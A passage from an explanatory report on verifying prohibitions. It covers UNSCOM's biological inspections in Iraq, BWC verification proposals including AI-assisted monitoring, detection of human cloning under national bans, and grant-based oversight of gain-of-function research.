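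The inspectors started with poor leads. Before the war, Western intelligence had missed Al Hakam, the main plant for producing germ agents, and had wrongly identified two other sites as production plants. Coalition aircraft bombed 19 storage bunkers, but not the places where Iraq had put its filled weapons. American photo analysts at first objected when the inspectors' findings contradicted theirs. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM, had the two groups study the photos together, and the analysts' interpretations improved.

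UNSCOM had to monitor many sites because equipment suitable for weapons work was spread across Iraq. By October 1995 it was monitoring 79 biological sites, including 35 universities and research centres and 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies. Only five of the 79 were known to have played a significant part in Iraq's old bioweapons programme.

Al Hakam was one of the five. Iraq said it had built the plant to make animal feed, but the United Nations (1995) reported that April that the design did not fit this purpose. Iraq had specified expensive air filters for a building that supposedly housed only animals for feeding trials. The layout and security resembled those of a military site, and no foreign supplier had ever visited. Iraq had also falsified the paperwork for a fermenter to show that it was for somewhere else. When inspectors asked for the ventilation plan of another building,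 officials said that page of the plans was lost.

None of this proved that Al Hakam had made weapons. By then the plant was making civilian products, which Saddam Hussein had authorised in 1991 as a cover. UNSCOM had 16 cameras there in 1995, but they could not show what the plant had done in 1990.

### Counting the growth medium

The strongest evidence came from accounting for growth medium, a nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq had imported a great deal of it. UNSCOM drew up a material balance, which compared the amount imported with the amount remaining and the amount that lawful users could have consumed.

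| Growth medium | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Imported in 1988 by one Iraqi purchasing agency | about 39 |
| Found in storage | about 22 |
| Missing | about 17 |
| Most that hospitals could have used in 1988–1994, at under 0.2 a year | 1.4 |
| Missing even if hospitals had used only this stock | at least 15.6 |

Iraq said that the medium was for diagnostic tests in hospitals. At the hospitals' declared rate of use, 39 tonnes would have lasted at least 195 years, and the manufacturers guaranteed it for only four or five. Iraq called the order a one-time mistake, but UNSCOM had evidence of further purchases in 1989 and 1990, and the health ministry had gone on buying its usual small quantities. The shipment also came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, whereas hospitals use packs of a kilogram or less because the medium spoils soon after opening.

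Iraq said that it had sent the missing 17 tonnes to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed them and all the records after the war. By this account, none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad, and nobody had tried to resupply the looted hospitals, although 22 tonnes of the same medium were in storage. Iraq produced delivery documents, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

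Sources differ slightly on the amounts. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, an article on a disarmament website, puts all imports before 1991 at 42 tonnes, which would raise the missing amount to about 20 tonnes. The conclusion is the same, because either figure is far more than hospitals could have used.

The count showed that Iraq's explanation was false, but not what Iraq had made, how much, or whether any of it was in weapons. UNSCOM claimed only a "high risk" that Iraq had used some of the growth medium to produce agents for weapons. A country that knows what inspectors are counting can also change its declarations to match. When Iraq drafted a new declaration in July 1995, UNSCOM strongly suspected that officials had chosen the production figures to account for the missing medium.

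The method also depended on Iraq's circumstances. Iraq had bought the medium abroad, so foreign companies had records, and Iraq had little civilian demand for it. A country with a large vaccine industry could have explained 39 tonnes much more easily. Iraq later learned to make its own medium, according to Smithson, so a count of imports might have missed a second attempt.

### The admission and the defection

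On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted for the first time that it had run an offensive programme and produced biological agents, though it denied putting them into weapons. UNSCOM's evidence had made its earlier denials hard to maintain, but sanctions also mattered. In May the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, had told Ekeus that Iraq would address the biological question if it saw good prospects of rejoining the international community.

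On 7 August General Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government invited Ekeus back to Baghdad, blamed Kamel for hiding information, and on 17 August admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Three days later an Iraqi minister directed Ekeus to a farm that he said had belonged to Kamel. Boxes in a locked chicken house there held more than half a million pages of documents, mostly about nuclear work.

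The government admitted to the weapons five days before Ekeus interviewed Kamel on 22 August, and on biology Kamel mostly confirmed what the inspectors put to him. UNSCOM/IAEA's *Note for the File* (1995), the official record of the conversation, shows Ekeus suggesting the figure of 25 warheads and Kamel agreeing. Kamel's departure mattered more than his testimony, presumably because the government expected him to talk and wanted to disclose the facts first.

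The inspectors had therefore established for themselves that Iraq had bought far more medium than it could explain, that it was lying about the purchases, and that Al Hakam did not look like a feed plant. Iraq's former suppliers had helped them, as The Independent reported that August. One potential supplier confirmed that Iraq had tried to order anthrax strains, which Iraq denied. After an insider had left, the Iraqi government itself disclosed the number of weapons, what was in them and where it had deployed them.

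Monitoring worked best on equipment that UNSCOM had already identified. UNSCOM had marked for destruction several machines bought for banned missile work, and in 1995 it told Iraq to stop using them. Iraqi staff kept running the machines, and monitoring cameras recorded them doing so. Iraq destroyed the machines that July.

Al Hakam was demolished in 1996. Smithson argues that Iraq disproves the conventional wisdom that biological inspections cannot work. She is right about production, because Iraq admitted it five weeks before Kamel fled. The case for inspections is weaker on the weapons themselves, which Iraq was still denying on 4 August 1995.

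### The accounts that never balanced

Iraq said it had destroyed its biological weapons and remaining agent in 1991, without inspectors present and on a spoken order that nobody could date. Kamel also told the inspectors "nothing remained". But destruction without witnesses or records is almost as hard to verify as secret production. In its 1999 report to the Security Council, UNSCOM wrote that it could not present a biological material balance because it had no firm basis for either side (United Nations (1999)). When the United States and its allies invaded in 2003, inspectors still could not confirm what had happened to about 2,160 kilograms of growth medium.

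Gaps like this could mean that Iraq was hiding something or that it had kept poor records. The American government assumed that Iraq was hiding something. A 2002 American intelligence estimate stated with "high confidence" that Iraq's biological programme was active and larger than before the 1991 war. It also stated that Iraq had mobile production units, a claim that an American presidential commission later traced to a single defector, code-named Curveball. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for banned weapons, found no active biological programme and no credible evidence of mobile weapons laboratories.

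To prove that the programme was gone, Iraq would have had to document the destruction at the time, and it had chosen not to.

### VEREX and the draft protocol

The discovery of Iraq's programme drew attention to the BWC's lack of verification. In 1991 the treaty's members set up a group of experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) describes the group's September 1993 report, which covered 21 measures, from reading scientific journals and satellite images to interviewing staff, taking samples and stationing monitors at a site. VEREX concluded that combinations of these measures would strengthen the treaty, but that some relied on technology that had technical shortcomings or was not widely available. The emphasis on combinations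 makes sense given Iraq, where the medium, the air filters and the false paperwork could each be explained but were hard to explain away together.

In 1994 the treaty's members created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a binding protocol. It held 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. The last version of its draft had more than 1,000 pairs of square brackets, which diplomats put around wording they have not agreed on. Its chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, then offered a compromise text. Under it, members would declare their biodefence programmes and certain other facilities. A new international organisation, with much weaker powers than UNSCOM's, would visit some of the declared sites and investigate suspected violations.

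On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the compromise, and the negotiations collapsed. Several other governments had also criticised the text, and some major powers partly shared the American concerns.

### The arguments over the protocol

The United States argued that the protocol would be ineffective because a government with a secret weapons plant would leave it off the list of declared sites, and visits to the listed sites would find equipment with an innocent explanation. The protocol's defenders could reply that a government that cheated would have to lie in writing and then keep the lie consistent. Iraq's lies about its hospitals gave inspectors claims to test. Even so, by 2001 most Western governments had stopped using the word "verification" and spoke of increasing confidence in compliance.

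False alarms were another worry, because an unresolved suspicion could damage a company or a government. If inspectors wrongly suspected one innocent site in 20, they would suspect about four of the 74 sites in Iraq with no known major role in the weapons programme, nearly as many as the five sites that had one. In a country without a weapons programme, every suspicion would be false. Inspectors can correct such mistakes by returning with more questions, as UNSCOM did for years, but a brief visit under the protocol would have given them less chance to do so.

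American drug and biotechnology companies feared that inspectors would steal trade secrets. One answer to this fear is managed access, in which a company may cover equipment or restrict sampling if it satisfies the inspectors in another way. Nikita Smidovich, a former UNSCOM inspector quoted by Revill and colleagues, said that the chemical industry had accepted inspections partly out of "historical guilt" over its role in chemical weapons, a guilt the biological industry did not share. Some people in the biological industry thought that inspections could work, and in 2004 Smithson published American industry experts' plans for monitoring the treaty.

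The American government also wanted to protect its biodefence work, because a visitor who learns which germs a country is preparing for may learn where it is vulnerable. But secret biodefence work looks suspicious to other countries. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb to study the threat. The government considered this lawful, but American analysts would probably have taken the same project in Russia as evidence of a violation.

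The United States was right that the protocol could not have reliably exposed a hidden programme, but this does not mean that having no protocol was better. Without one, members were left with voluntary exchanges of information and with the Article V and VI procedures that had achieved so little against the Soviet Union.

### New proposals

For two decades the members made little progress on verification. In 2022 their Ninth Review Conference created a working group to develop measures to strengthen the treaty, "including possible legally binding measures". *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024) lists Russia's accusations about Ukrainian laboratories among the events that revived discussion of verification. James Revill of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) saw some progress at a three-day discussion in December 2023. His *How the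 Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* (2024) notes that the group recognised methods unavailable to the negotiators of the 1990s, including searches of open sources and microbial forensics, which uses laboratory analysis to help trace where a germ came from. Forensics can help explain an outbreak such as the one in Sverdlovsk, but it gives no warning of a programme that has not released any germs.

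In 2022, Revill and colleagues proposed three steps: a second VEREX to test newer tools, clear procedures for handling accusations under Articles V and VI, and more capacity than the treaty's three-person support unit could provide. These steps would show governments what current methods can detect and give accusers a clearer route to an investigation, but they would not by themselves get inspectors into laboratories. Health agencies could not replace inspectors either. UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023) notes that the World Health Organization and its counterparts for food and animal health can help explain a suspicious outbreak, but that this expert information does not amount to a finding on compliance.

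The International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, has published a more detailed plan. In *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, Zakaria and Naik (2025) propose that a BWC body combine members' annual declarations with disease reports, trade data, scientific papers and satellite images. AI would search these data for unusual patterns, such as odd purchases, new buildings or strange outbreaks, and more intrusive on-site checks would follow where the evidence justified them.

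The body would also grade each country on a five-step scale from "fully compliant" to "incomplete compliance". Because the grades would reflect reporting and safety measures, a government that filed its forms and had good laboratory rules could get the top grade while running a secret programme. An honest but poor country that filed nothing would get the bottom grade. Zakaria and Naik acknowledge that the top grade shows only responsible behaviour, and that proving a violation would take an investigation of an outbreak. Such an investigation would come after the agent had escaped or been used.

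*The INTENT Framework* (2025), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, addresses the general purpose criterion. It calls the difficulty of proving malicious intent the treaty's critical weakness and proposes indicators in four areas: technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency. These would make it easier to see whether a laboratory's management and openness fit its stated purpose. Al Hakam would have done badly on transparency, but so would a secretive but lawful biodefence laboratory.

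The range of threats to monitor is also growing. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that new measures must cover threats to agriculture and materiel and AI-enabled risks, as well as the more familiar dangers. The agricultural threat dates back at least to the late 1980s, when Iraq harvested considerable quantities of grain infected with a wheat disease.

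### AI as an inspector's tool

The United States had ended the earlier talks, but in September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the country would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". He did not explain in the speech how the system would work.

Iraq's purchases of growth medium show where AI might help most. Iraq bought from more than one foreign company, and no single seller had reason to compare the total with the needs of Iraqi hospitals. An AI system with access to all the sales records could have made that comparison soon after the orders, years before UNSCOM did. AI could also check building work against declared projects, or notice that a group of scientists had stopped publishing.

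The system would still depend on the data that companies and governments share. It could not count growth medium that a country made itself and did not report, and purchase records would not show the purpose of an experiment that looks defensive. Searching many thousands of lawful laboratories would also produce many more false alarms, which people would have to resolve, often by visiting the laboratories. AI would not have corrected the 2002 estimate on Iraq, because the problem was a source who was wrong.

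Trust may be harder to achieve than accuracy. Russia or China would have little reason to accept an accusation from an American AI system unless their own experts could examine the data and repeat the analysis, and some of the best data would be secret intelligence. Smithson thinks that even with a useful AI system, the treaty would still need inspectors to provide concrete evidence and dismantle any programme they found.

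### The negotiations in December 2026

The working group has not agreed on any of this. Its ninth and penultimate session, in August 2026, made progress on a body to review scientific developments, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Members remained divided over controls on transferring biological materials and technology, with some wanting easier access for peaceful uses and others wanting to keep their right to refuse exports that might contribute to weapons. The group is supposed to make recommendations on seven subjects, including compliance and verification, and after August it had five negotiating days left to finish its report.

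The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the delegates in a video message that the treaty still provided no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Any recommendations will go to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. The treaty's members decide on them by consensus, so a single government can block them.

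## Human cloning bans and how a violation would show

A cloned child would be better evidence of a violation than most of what a bioweapons programme leaves behind. But that evidence would come only after the birth, and many of the people involved before then might not know they were helping to clone anyone.

### What the laws forbid

Britain at first relied on its fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, to refuse a licence to anyone wanting to clone a person. Klotzko's *A Cloning Emergency in Britain?* describes a court challenge by the campaign group Pro-Life Alliance. The regulator's powers came from a 1990 law written with fertilised embryos in mind, and cloning involves no fertilisation. On 15 November 2001 the High Court ruled that the law did not cover cloned embryos. The Department of Health's (2001) notes on the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001*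 explain that the regulator therefore could not ban cloning by refusing licences. The Act became law 19 days after the ruling, with a maximum sentence of ten years.

In 2004, Canada made it a crime to create a human clone, whether for research or for birth. Implanting a cloned or gene-edited human embryo in a person or an animal has been a crime in China since March 2021. The maximum sentence is seven years, according to China Daily's *China ups IPR protection, lowers criminal liability age in new law amendment*.

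The United States has no federal ban on human cloning. Hardly anyone in Congress defended cloning babies, but members disagreed about research cloning. In 2002 the President's Council on Bioethics agreed unanimously that reproductive cloning should be illegal, but split 10 to 7 in favour of a four-year moratorium on research cloning (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The House of Representatives passed a ban on both in 2001, by 265 votes to 162, and again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2007 the House rejected a ban on reproductive cloning alone by 213 votes to 204. The House votes are taken from The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, part of a 2015 report that argued for banning both kinds.

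At that time, seven states banned all human cloning, ten banned only reproductive cloning, and more than half had no law on cloning. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, had written in 1998 that anyone who wanted to clone a person needed its permission, which it would refuse. Some lawyers doubted that the FDA had this authority, and no court had ruled on the question.

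The same disagreement weakened the international rule. The United Nations began work in December 2001 on a binding convention against reproductive cloning but ended up with a declaration, which the General Assembly adopted on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions (United Nations, 2005). The declaration asks governments to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. McCook reported in *UN bans reproductive cloning* that one diplomat called the text intentionally ambiguous. A government that permits research cloning can read an exemption into "inasmuch as". The declaration has no provision for monitoring or for governments to report what they have done.

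### Gaps left by technical definitions

Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, and most cloned mammals since, by nuclear transfer. They take an egg, remove its nucleus (the part of a cell that holds nearly all its DNA), and replace it with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal they want to copy. They then stimulate the egg to divide.

American laws have tended to describe nuclear transfer, so a different procedure may be legal. California's first statute covered only the transfer of a nucleus into a human egg, and would not have applied to someone who used a cow's egg. In *Not Waiting for Congress to Act, Some States Move to Ban Human Cloning*, Sonfield found in 2002 that of five state bans, only Rhode Island's also covered splitting an embryo to make twins. Splitting does work in primates, and *Health Status of Adult Cynomolgus and Rhesus Monkeys Produced by Embryo Splitting* examined adults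 produced this way. It may worry legislators less because it cannot copy an adult.

The alternative is to define the offence by its result. Canadian law defines a clone as any embryo that, through manipulation, has a full double set of chromosomes from a single human being, fetus or embryo. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning*, the bioethicist Bernard Lo and colleagues proposed something similar after biologists learned to turn body cells back into an embryo-like state. They would forbid placing in a womb any entity that could develop into a person and is genetically almost identical to someone who is living or has lived. This wording helps investigators because a laboratory can test for genetic identity.

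In 2008, the UK Parliament took a third approach, replacing the 2001 Act with rules on what clinics may do. Clinics may place an embryo in a woman only if it comes from a permitted egg and sperm, its DNA is unaltered and no cells have been added. Legislators no longer have to foresee every cloning technique, but any new treatment that alters an embryo is illegal until the government makes an exception, which it can do for techniques that prevent serious mitochondrial disease, an inherited disorder of the cell's energy supply.

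### Who would learn of an attempt

Reproductive cloning needs the cooperation of many people, most of whom would see something that looks like ordinary fertility treatment.

| Step | Who takes part | What they would probably know |
|---|---|---|
| Taking body cells | The person to be copied, a doctor | The person may know the purpose; a small skin sample has many other uses |
| Collecting eggs | Egg donors, a fertility clinic | That somebody wants eggs for treatment or research |
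| Making the embryo | Laboratory staff | That this is cloning |
| Transfer to the womb | A doctor, the surrogate mother | That the embryo came from a laboratory, as in any IVF treatment |
| Pregnancy | The surrogate, midwives, doctors | That something is wrong, if many pregnancies fail |
| Birth | Hospital staff, a registrar | That there is a baby, possibly a sick one |
| Childhood | The family, doctors, the child | That the child increasingly resembles someone |

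Only the laboratory staff and whoever commissioned the work need to know that it is human cloning. Their equipment would not reveal the violation, because fertility clinics use similar microscopes and culture dishes, and companies can legally clone animals. *Endangered Przewalski's Horse, Equus przewalskii, Cloned from Historically Cryopreserved Cells*, for example, describes how a Texas company cloned a rare wild horse from cells in a zoo's freezer.

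Unlike the staff of the Soviet weapons programme, a nurse or surrogate who became suspicious could go to the police or a newspaper in most countries with a ban. The chance that somebody does so depends on how many people a cloning attempt involves.

### How many women an attempt would need

Experiments on monkeys are the nearest guide to human cloning. In 2018 researchers in Shanghai reported the first two monkeys cloned by nuclear transfer, both from fetal cells. They had less success with adult cells, according to Live Science's *Monkeys Have Been Cloned, Paving the Way for Human Cloning*. *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) then reported five clones of a 16-month-old male.

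Rhesus monkeys proved harder to clone. In *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application in monkey somatic cell nuclear transfer* (2024), Liao, Zhang and colleagues had no lasting success with the standard method, but produced one healthy animal by using an ordinary fertilised embryo to supply the cells that form most of the placenta.

| Experiment | Surrogates | Pregnancies | Live births | Survivors |
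|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed macaques, fetal cells (2018) | 21 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Long-tailed macaques, adult cells (2018) | 42 | 22 | 2 | 0 |
| Long-tailed macaques, young male's cells (2019) | 65 | 16 | 5 | 5 |
| Rhesus monkeys, standard method (2024) | 96 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Rhesus monkeys, replacement placenta (2024) | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The 2019 experiment is the best basis for an estimate, because it copied an animal that was already born and had several survivors. One surrogate in 13 had a baby that lived. If each human surrogate had the same chance, independently of the others, the probability of at least one surviving baby from n surrogates would be

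1 − (12/13)ⁿ

Nine surrogates would give slightly better than even odds, and 29 would give 90 per cent.

Liu and colleagues transferred an average of five embryos to each surrogate, so 29 surrogates would need 145. DW's *Chinese scientists clone monkeys for first time* reports that the Shanghai team used 127 eggs in 2018. Those eggs yielded the 79 embryos it transferred, and at that rate 145 embryos would take about 233 eggs. California Healthline's *Stem Cell Researcher Fabricated Evidence in Earlier Article* reports that a South Korean cloning laboratory collected 2,061 eggs from 129 women, or about 16 each. A 90 per cent chance of success would require about 15 egg donors as well as the 29 surrogates. About seven of the surrogates would become pregnant, and about five of those seven would lose the pregnancy.

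This estimate is rough because human embryos may respond better or worse than monkey embryos, and doctors would hesitate to transfer five at once. Someone would also have about an 8 per cent chance of succeeding with the first surrogate. The first two experiments with adult or rhesus cells had no survivors, so the true number could be much higher than 29.

Cloning would be easier to keep secret if the technique improved, because fewer women would be involved. Suppose, for illustration, that each woman has a 2 per cent chance of becoming suspicious and reporting it. With 44 women, the chance of at least one report is 59 per cent. If a third of the surrogates had a surviving baby, six surrogates and three egg donors would be enough for the same 90 per cent chance of success. The chance of a report would then fall to 17 per cent.

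The technique has not improved much. The replacement-placenta method produced one survivor from seven surrogates, which is too few to calculate a rate, and each attempt also uses up a fertilised embryo. In Scientific American's *Meet ReTro, the First Cloned Rhesus Monkey to Reach Adulthood*, the geneticist Lluís Montoliu judged the method's efficiency to be similar to that of the standard method or even lower. Samiec (2024) reported in *Molecular Mechanisms of Somatic Cell Cloning and Other Assisted Reproductive Technologies* that between 0.1 and 5 per cent of reconstructed eggs lead to offspring across all mammals.

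### The test that would confirm a clone

To prove that their monkeys were clones, Liu and colleagues compared 29 places in the nuclear DNA where a short sequence repeats, because the number of repeats varies between individuals. All five young monkeys matched the male that had supplied the skin cells, and none matched its surrogate or egg donor. Proving that a human had been cloned would require the same evidence.

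Such a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, even within a family. If full siblings had a 40 per cent chance of matching at each of the 29 places, independently of the others, they would match at all of them about three times in a trillion.

Natural identical twins do match everywhere, but a large age gap normally rules them out. Mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, provide another check because they carry a little DNA of their own. A clone gets nearly all of this DNA from the egg, so the young monkeys' mitochondrial DNA matched that of their egg donors and differed from the male's. Natural identical twins share mitochondrial DNA as well. The mitochondrial check doesn't work if a woman is cloned using her own eggs.

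Testing whether a child is a clone requires a DNA sample from the person who was copied, because a clone's DNA sequence looks normal. Like anyone else, a clone has one set of chromosomes from a man and one from a woman, who are the parents of the person copied. If a woman raised a clone of herself, a routine maternity test would reveal it, since the child's DNA would match hers completely instead of by half. If the child was a clone of a stranger, the same test would show only that the woman was not the genetic mother, which is also true when a child is born from a donated egg. Investigators would then need some idea of who had been copied.

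Cloning leaves other traces. Liao and colleagues found that some genes in the placentas of cloned monkeys had lost chemical marks that normally control their activity. A similar loss of marks might one day identify a human clone without the other person's sample, but the experiment did not test this, and hospitals usually discard placentas.

### Research cloning ends without a birth

Research cloning starts with the same cells, eggs and laboratory work as reproductive cloning. After four or five days the embryo has 64 to 200 cells, and scientists take it apart to grow stem cells, which can develop into many kinds of tissue.

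Where the law permits research on cloned embryos, as in Britain, their presence in a laboratory is not a violation. The crime begins when a doctor transfers one to a womb, a short procedure that looks like any other embryo transfer. Where the law bans cloning for research as well as reproduction, the embryos themselves prove a violation. Such a ban is harder to police, though, because there may be no surrogate, failed pregnancy or child to draw attention to the laboratory. In that case, the evidence consists of cells, egg records and what staff remember.

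Supporters of research cloning say that a heavy penalty for transferring a cloned embryo to a womb is enough to prevent misuse of the research. The New Atlantis replies that each laboratory advance brings cloned children closer. It cites scientists in Oregon who built on earlier work with monkeys and, in 2013, became the first to derive stem cells from cloned human embryos. Oregon had no cloning law, so the scientists had no reason to hide their work and published the results.

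### Clonaid

Clonaid was a company linked to the Raelians, a religious movement whose members believe that extraterrestrials created life on Earth. On 27 December 2002 its director, Brigitte Boisselier, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve and promised independent DNA tests. Michael Guillen, a former television science editor, offered to arrange them. In January 2003 he suspended the effort because his experts could not reach the family, and said the announcement might be a hoax. Clonaid blamed a Florida lawyer who had asked a court to appoint a guardian for the baby, which it said had made the parents afraid of losing her.

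That fear would have been understandable in real parents, but an independent doctor could have taken samples from the mother and the child without publishing their names. The doctor would have needed to be independent because Clonaid could have faked a perfect match by sending in two samples from one woman.

Clonaid never produced any proof, and nobody at the time had cloned even a monkey from a body cell, so disbelief is reasonable. Still, outsiders could not strictly disprove the claim, since they had no child to examine and no way to show that she did not exist.

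### Hwang Woo-suk

Hwang Woo-suk, a South Korean veterinary scientist, reported in the journal *Science* in 2004 that his team had cloned a human embryo and grown stem cells from it. In 2005 he reported 11 more sets of stem cells, each matched to a patient. He had invented results rather than hidden a forbidden success, but his case shows who can see what happens inside a cloning laboratory.

In June 2005 a doctor who had worked for Hwang emailed an investigative programme on MBC, a South Korean broadcaster, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korean Cloning Scandal Takes Toll on Whistle-Blowers*. The producers spent months on the story, but in November they broadcast only the part about Hwang using eggs from his own female researchers. The network received more than 500,000 angry emails and took the programme off the air.

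Other scientists then found evidence in Hwang's own publications. On 4 December one of them anonymously posted two apparently identical photographs on a website for biologists, one of a supposed clone's stem cells and the other an older picture of stem cells. The next day another scientist questioned the published DNA results. MBC broadcast the full allegation on 15 December.

Seoul National University, Hwang's employer, tested the 2004 stem cells and found that they did not match the person from whom Hwang claimed to have cloned them, according to the extracts in Bioethics Today's *Hwang Woo-suk Fabrication*. The journal's reviewers had seen only data that Hwang's team had made up. The university found that Hwang's cloned dog appeared genuine, the Los Angeles Times reported, so the investigation could also confirm a real clone.

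The warning came from a doctor in the laboratory, not from any of the 129 women who had given eggs, which fits the idea that few participants know enough to raise the alarm. He lost his hospital job as a result and kept silent for eight years before identifying himself as Young-Joon Ryu, according to the Center for Genetics and Society.

### He Jiankui

The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke a closely related rule. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. Antonio Regalado of *MIT Technology Review* had reported on the project on 25 November, after finding documents in China's public register of clinical trials. The Associated Press, whose reporters had already interviewed He, published its own story within hours.

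He Jiankui's team had publicly registered the trial only that month, long after the pregnancy began. Leading medical journals refuse to publish trials that are not on a public register, so a scientist who wants recognition has a reason to leave this kind of record. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and at least one had known of the pregnancy for months, but none alerted the public. The news broke after the twins were born, too late to prevent the violation.

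Soon after the announcement, the Library of Congress (2018) found that Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade what He Jiankui did but set no penalties. A clinic that broke the separate rules on fertility treatment faced a fine of up to 30,000 yuan, then about $4,300. Even so, a court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019 for illegally editing human embryos, according to the Global Times. Li, in *The criminal law regulatory logic and future pathways of gene editing technology in China*, calls the scandal a turning point after which China moved from administrative rules and ethical guidelines towards criminal law. The 2021 offence, which also covers cloning, was one result. A newer regulation, posted by Peking Union Medical College Hospital (2026), classes implanting altered embryos as clinical research and requires laboratory and animal studies first.

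Clonaid, Hwang and He all wanted public credit, and each announced a result. Their cases are therefore little help in judging how anyone would discover a wealthy client who wanted a clone without publicity. No one has confirmed the birth of a human clone, though a lack of demand may explain this as much as the law does.

Recent ventures in embryo editing have also been public. In 2025 two American companies, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced research on editing embryos to prevent inherited disease. Companies that raise money and recruit scientists openly are easy to monitor in their home country, but they could take the final, forbidden step of starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo in a country that does not ban it.

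### Why the National Academies wanted a law

The US National Academies' *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002) concluded that a voluntary agreement among scientists not to clone people would not be enough, and recommended a legal ban with substantial penalties. The reason for a ban was safety: most cloned animals died before birth, and many of the rest were abnormal.

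Voluntary restraint had worked once before. In the mid-1970s, molecular biologists suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until a conference at Asilomar in California had discussed safety rules. The Academies said this succeeded because the scientists best able to do the work agreed to wait, and because most American biologists depended on federal grants, which they could lose if they broke the rules that followed.

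Neither condition held for cloning. Boisselier and two fertility specialists, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, had told the Academies' workshop in August 2001 that their organisations intended to clone people. They had private money and were likely to work outside the United States. Many private fertility clinics had the necessary skills and took no federal research funds. A clinic could also avoid ethics board review by calling cloning an "innovative therapy" instead of research.

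The argument against relying on voluntary compliance is convincing, but a penalty deters people only if they expect to be caught. The National Academies admitted that American monitoring of experimental fertility treatment was so limited that important data were missing or hard to find. Their panel had no mandate to examine this problem, so it suggested further study instead of recommending new reporting duties for clinics. Britain's regulator licenses every clinic, public or private. Without similar oversight, an American ban would have depended heavily on insiders to report violations, and it would not have stopped anyone who worked abroad.

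## Gain-of-function research: control through grants

The United States controls gain-of-function research through scientists' dependence on federal grants, which also helped enforce the safety rules that followed the Asilomar conference. A government that funds an experiment can read about it before it begins, which the weapons inspectors in Iraq could never do. But nearly all of its information comes from the scientist it is checking, and it may not learn of experiments that someone else funds.

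### What a funder sees

An agency such as NIH advertises money for research, and scientists submit proposals. Expert reviewers judge each proposal's scientific merit. Officials consider how dangerous the pathogen and the experiment are and whether the precautions are good enough, and they can refuse to fund the work. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes these steps at HHS and its agencies. Successful applicants receive a notice of award that sets the conditions of the grant. They then report their progress, usually once a year, and eventually publish their results.

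| Stage | What the funder sees | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The pathogen, the planned experiments, the people and places | Experiments that the scientist adds later or describes loosely |
| Review | Experts' opinions of the likely result | A result that nobody expected |
| Progress report | Results up to a year old, in the scientist's own words | Results that arrive late or not at all |
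| Publication | Finished work that other scientists can examine | Anything unpublished |

Scientists can also break a gain-of-function rule by accident, unlike a ban on human cloning. A virologist who alters a virus may not know whether the new version will be more dangerous than the original, and the experiment may be meant to find out. The rules therefore have to cover what a scientist should have expected as well as what happened, and experts can disagree in good faith about what to expect.

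### The bird flu experiments and a voluntary pause

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. HHS had funded the research, so officials could have read about it earlier, but the public argument began only after the announcement.

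The work had a defensible purpose. H5N1 occasionally infects people but does not pass easily between them, and the experiments identified types of mutation that might allow it to spread more easily. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed said that this kind of research had advanced scientific knowledge, though one of them thought the advances were only incremental. The literature was divided on whether it had helped prevent pandemics.

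On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause and ended it a year later. Nobody checked whether they kept their word, so the lack of reported violations is weak evidence that they did. Still, they probably did, because few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew one another, and a secret result is of little use to a scientist who wants to publish.

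The researchers who ended the pause in January 2013 asked colleagues in the United States, and those abroad with American funding, to wait for the government's conditions. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that the government released two policy documents on 21 February, covering work on H5N1 and certain other pathogens and toxins.

### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

Accidents at government laboratories increased the pressure for tighter rules, although none involved enhanced viruses. In June 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) mistakenly sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory. In July, researchers at the Food and Drug Administration found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a cold room. The White House announced the funding pause that October.

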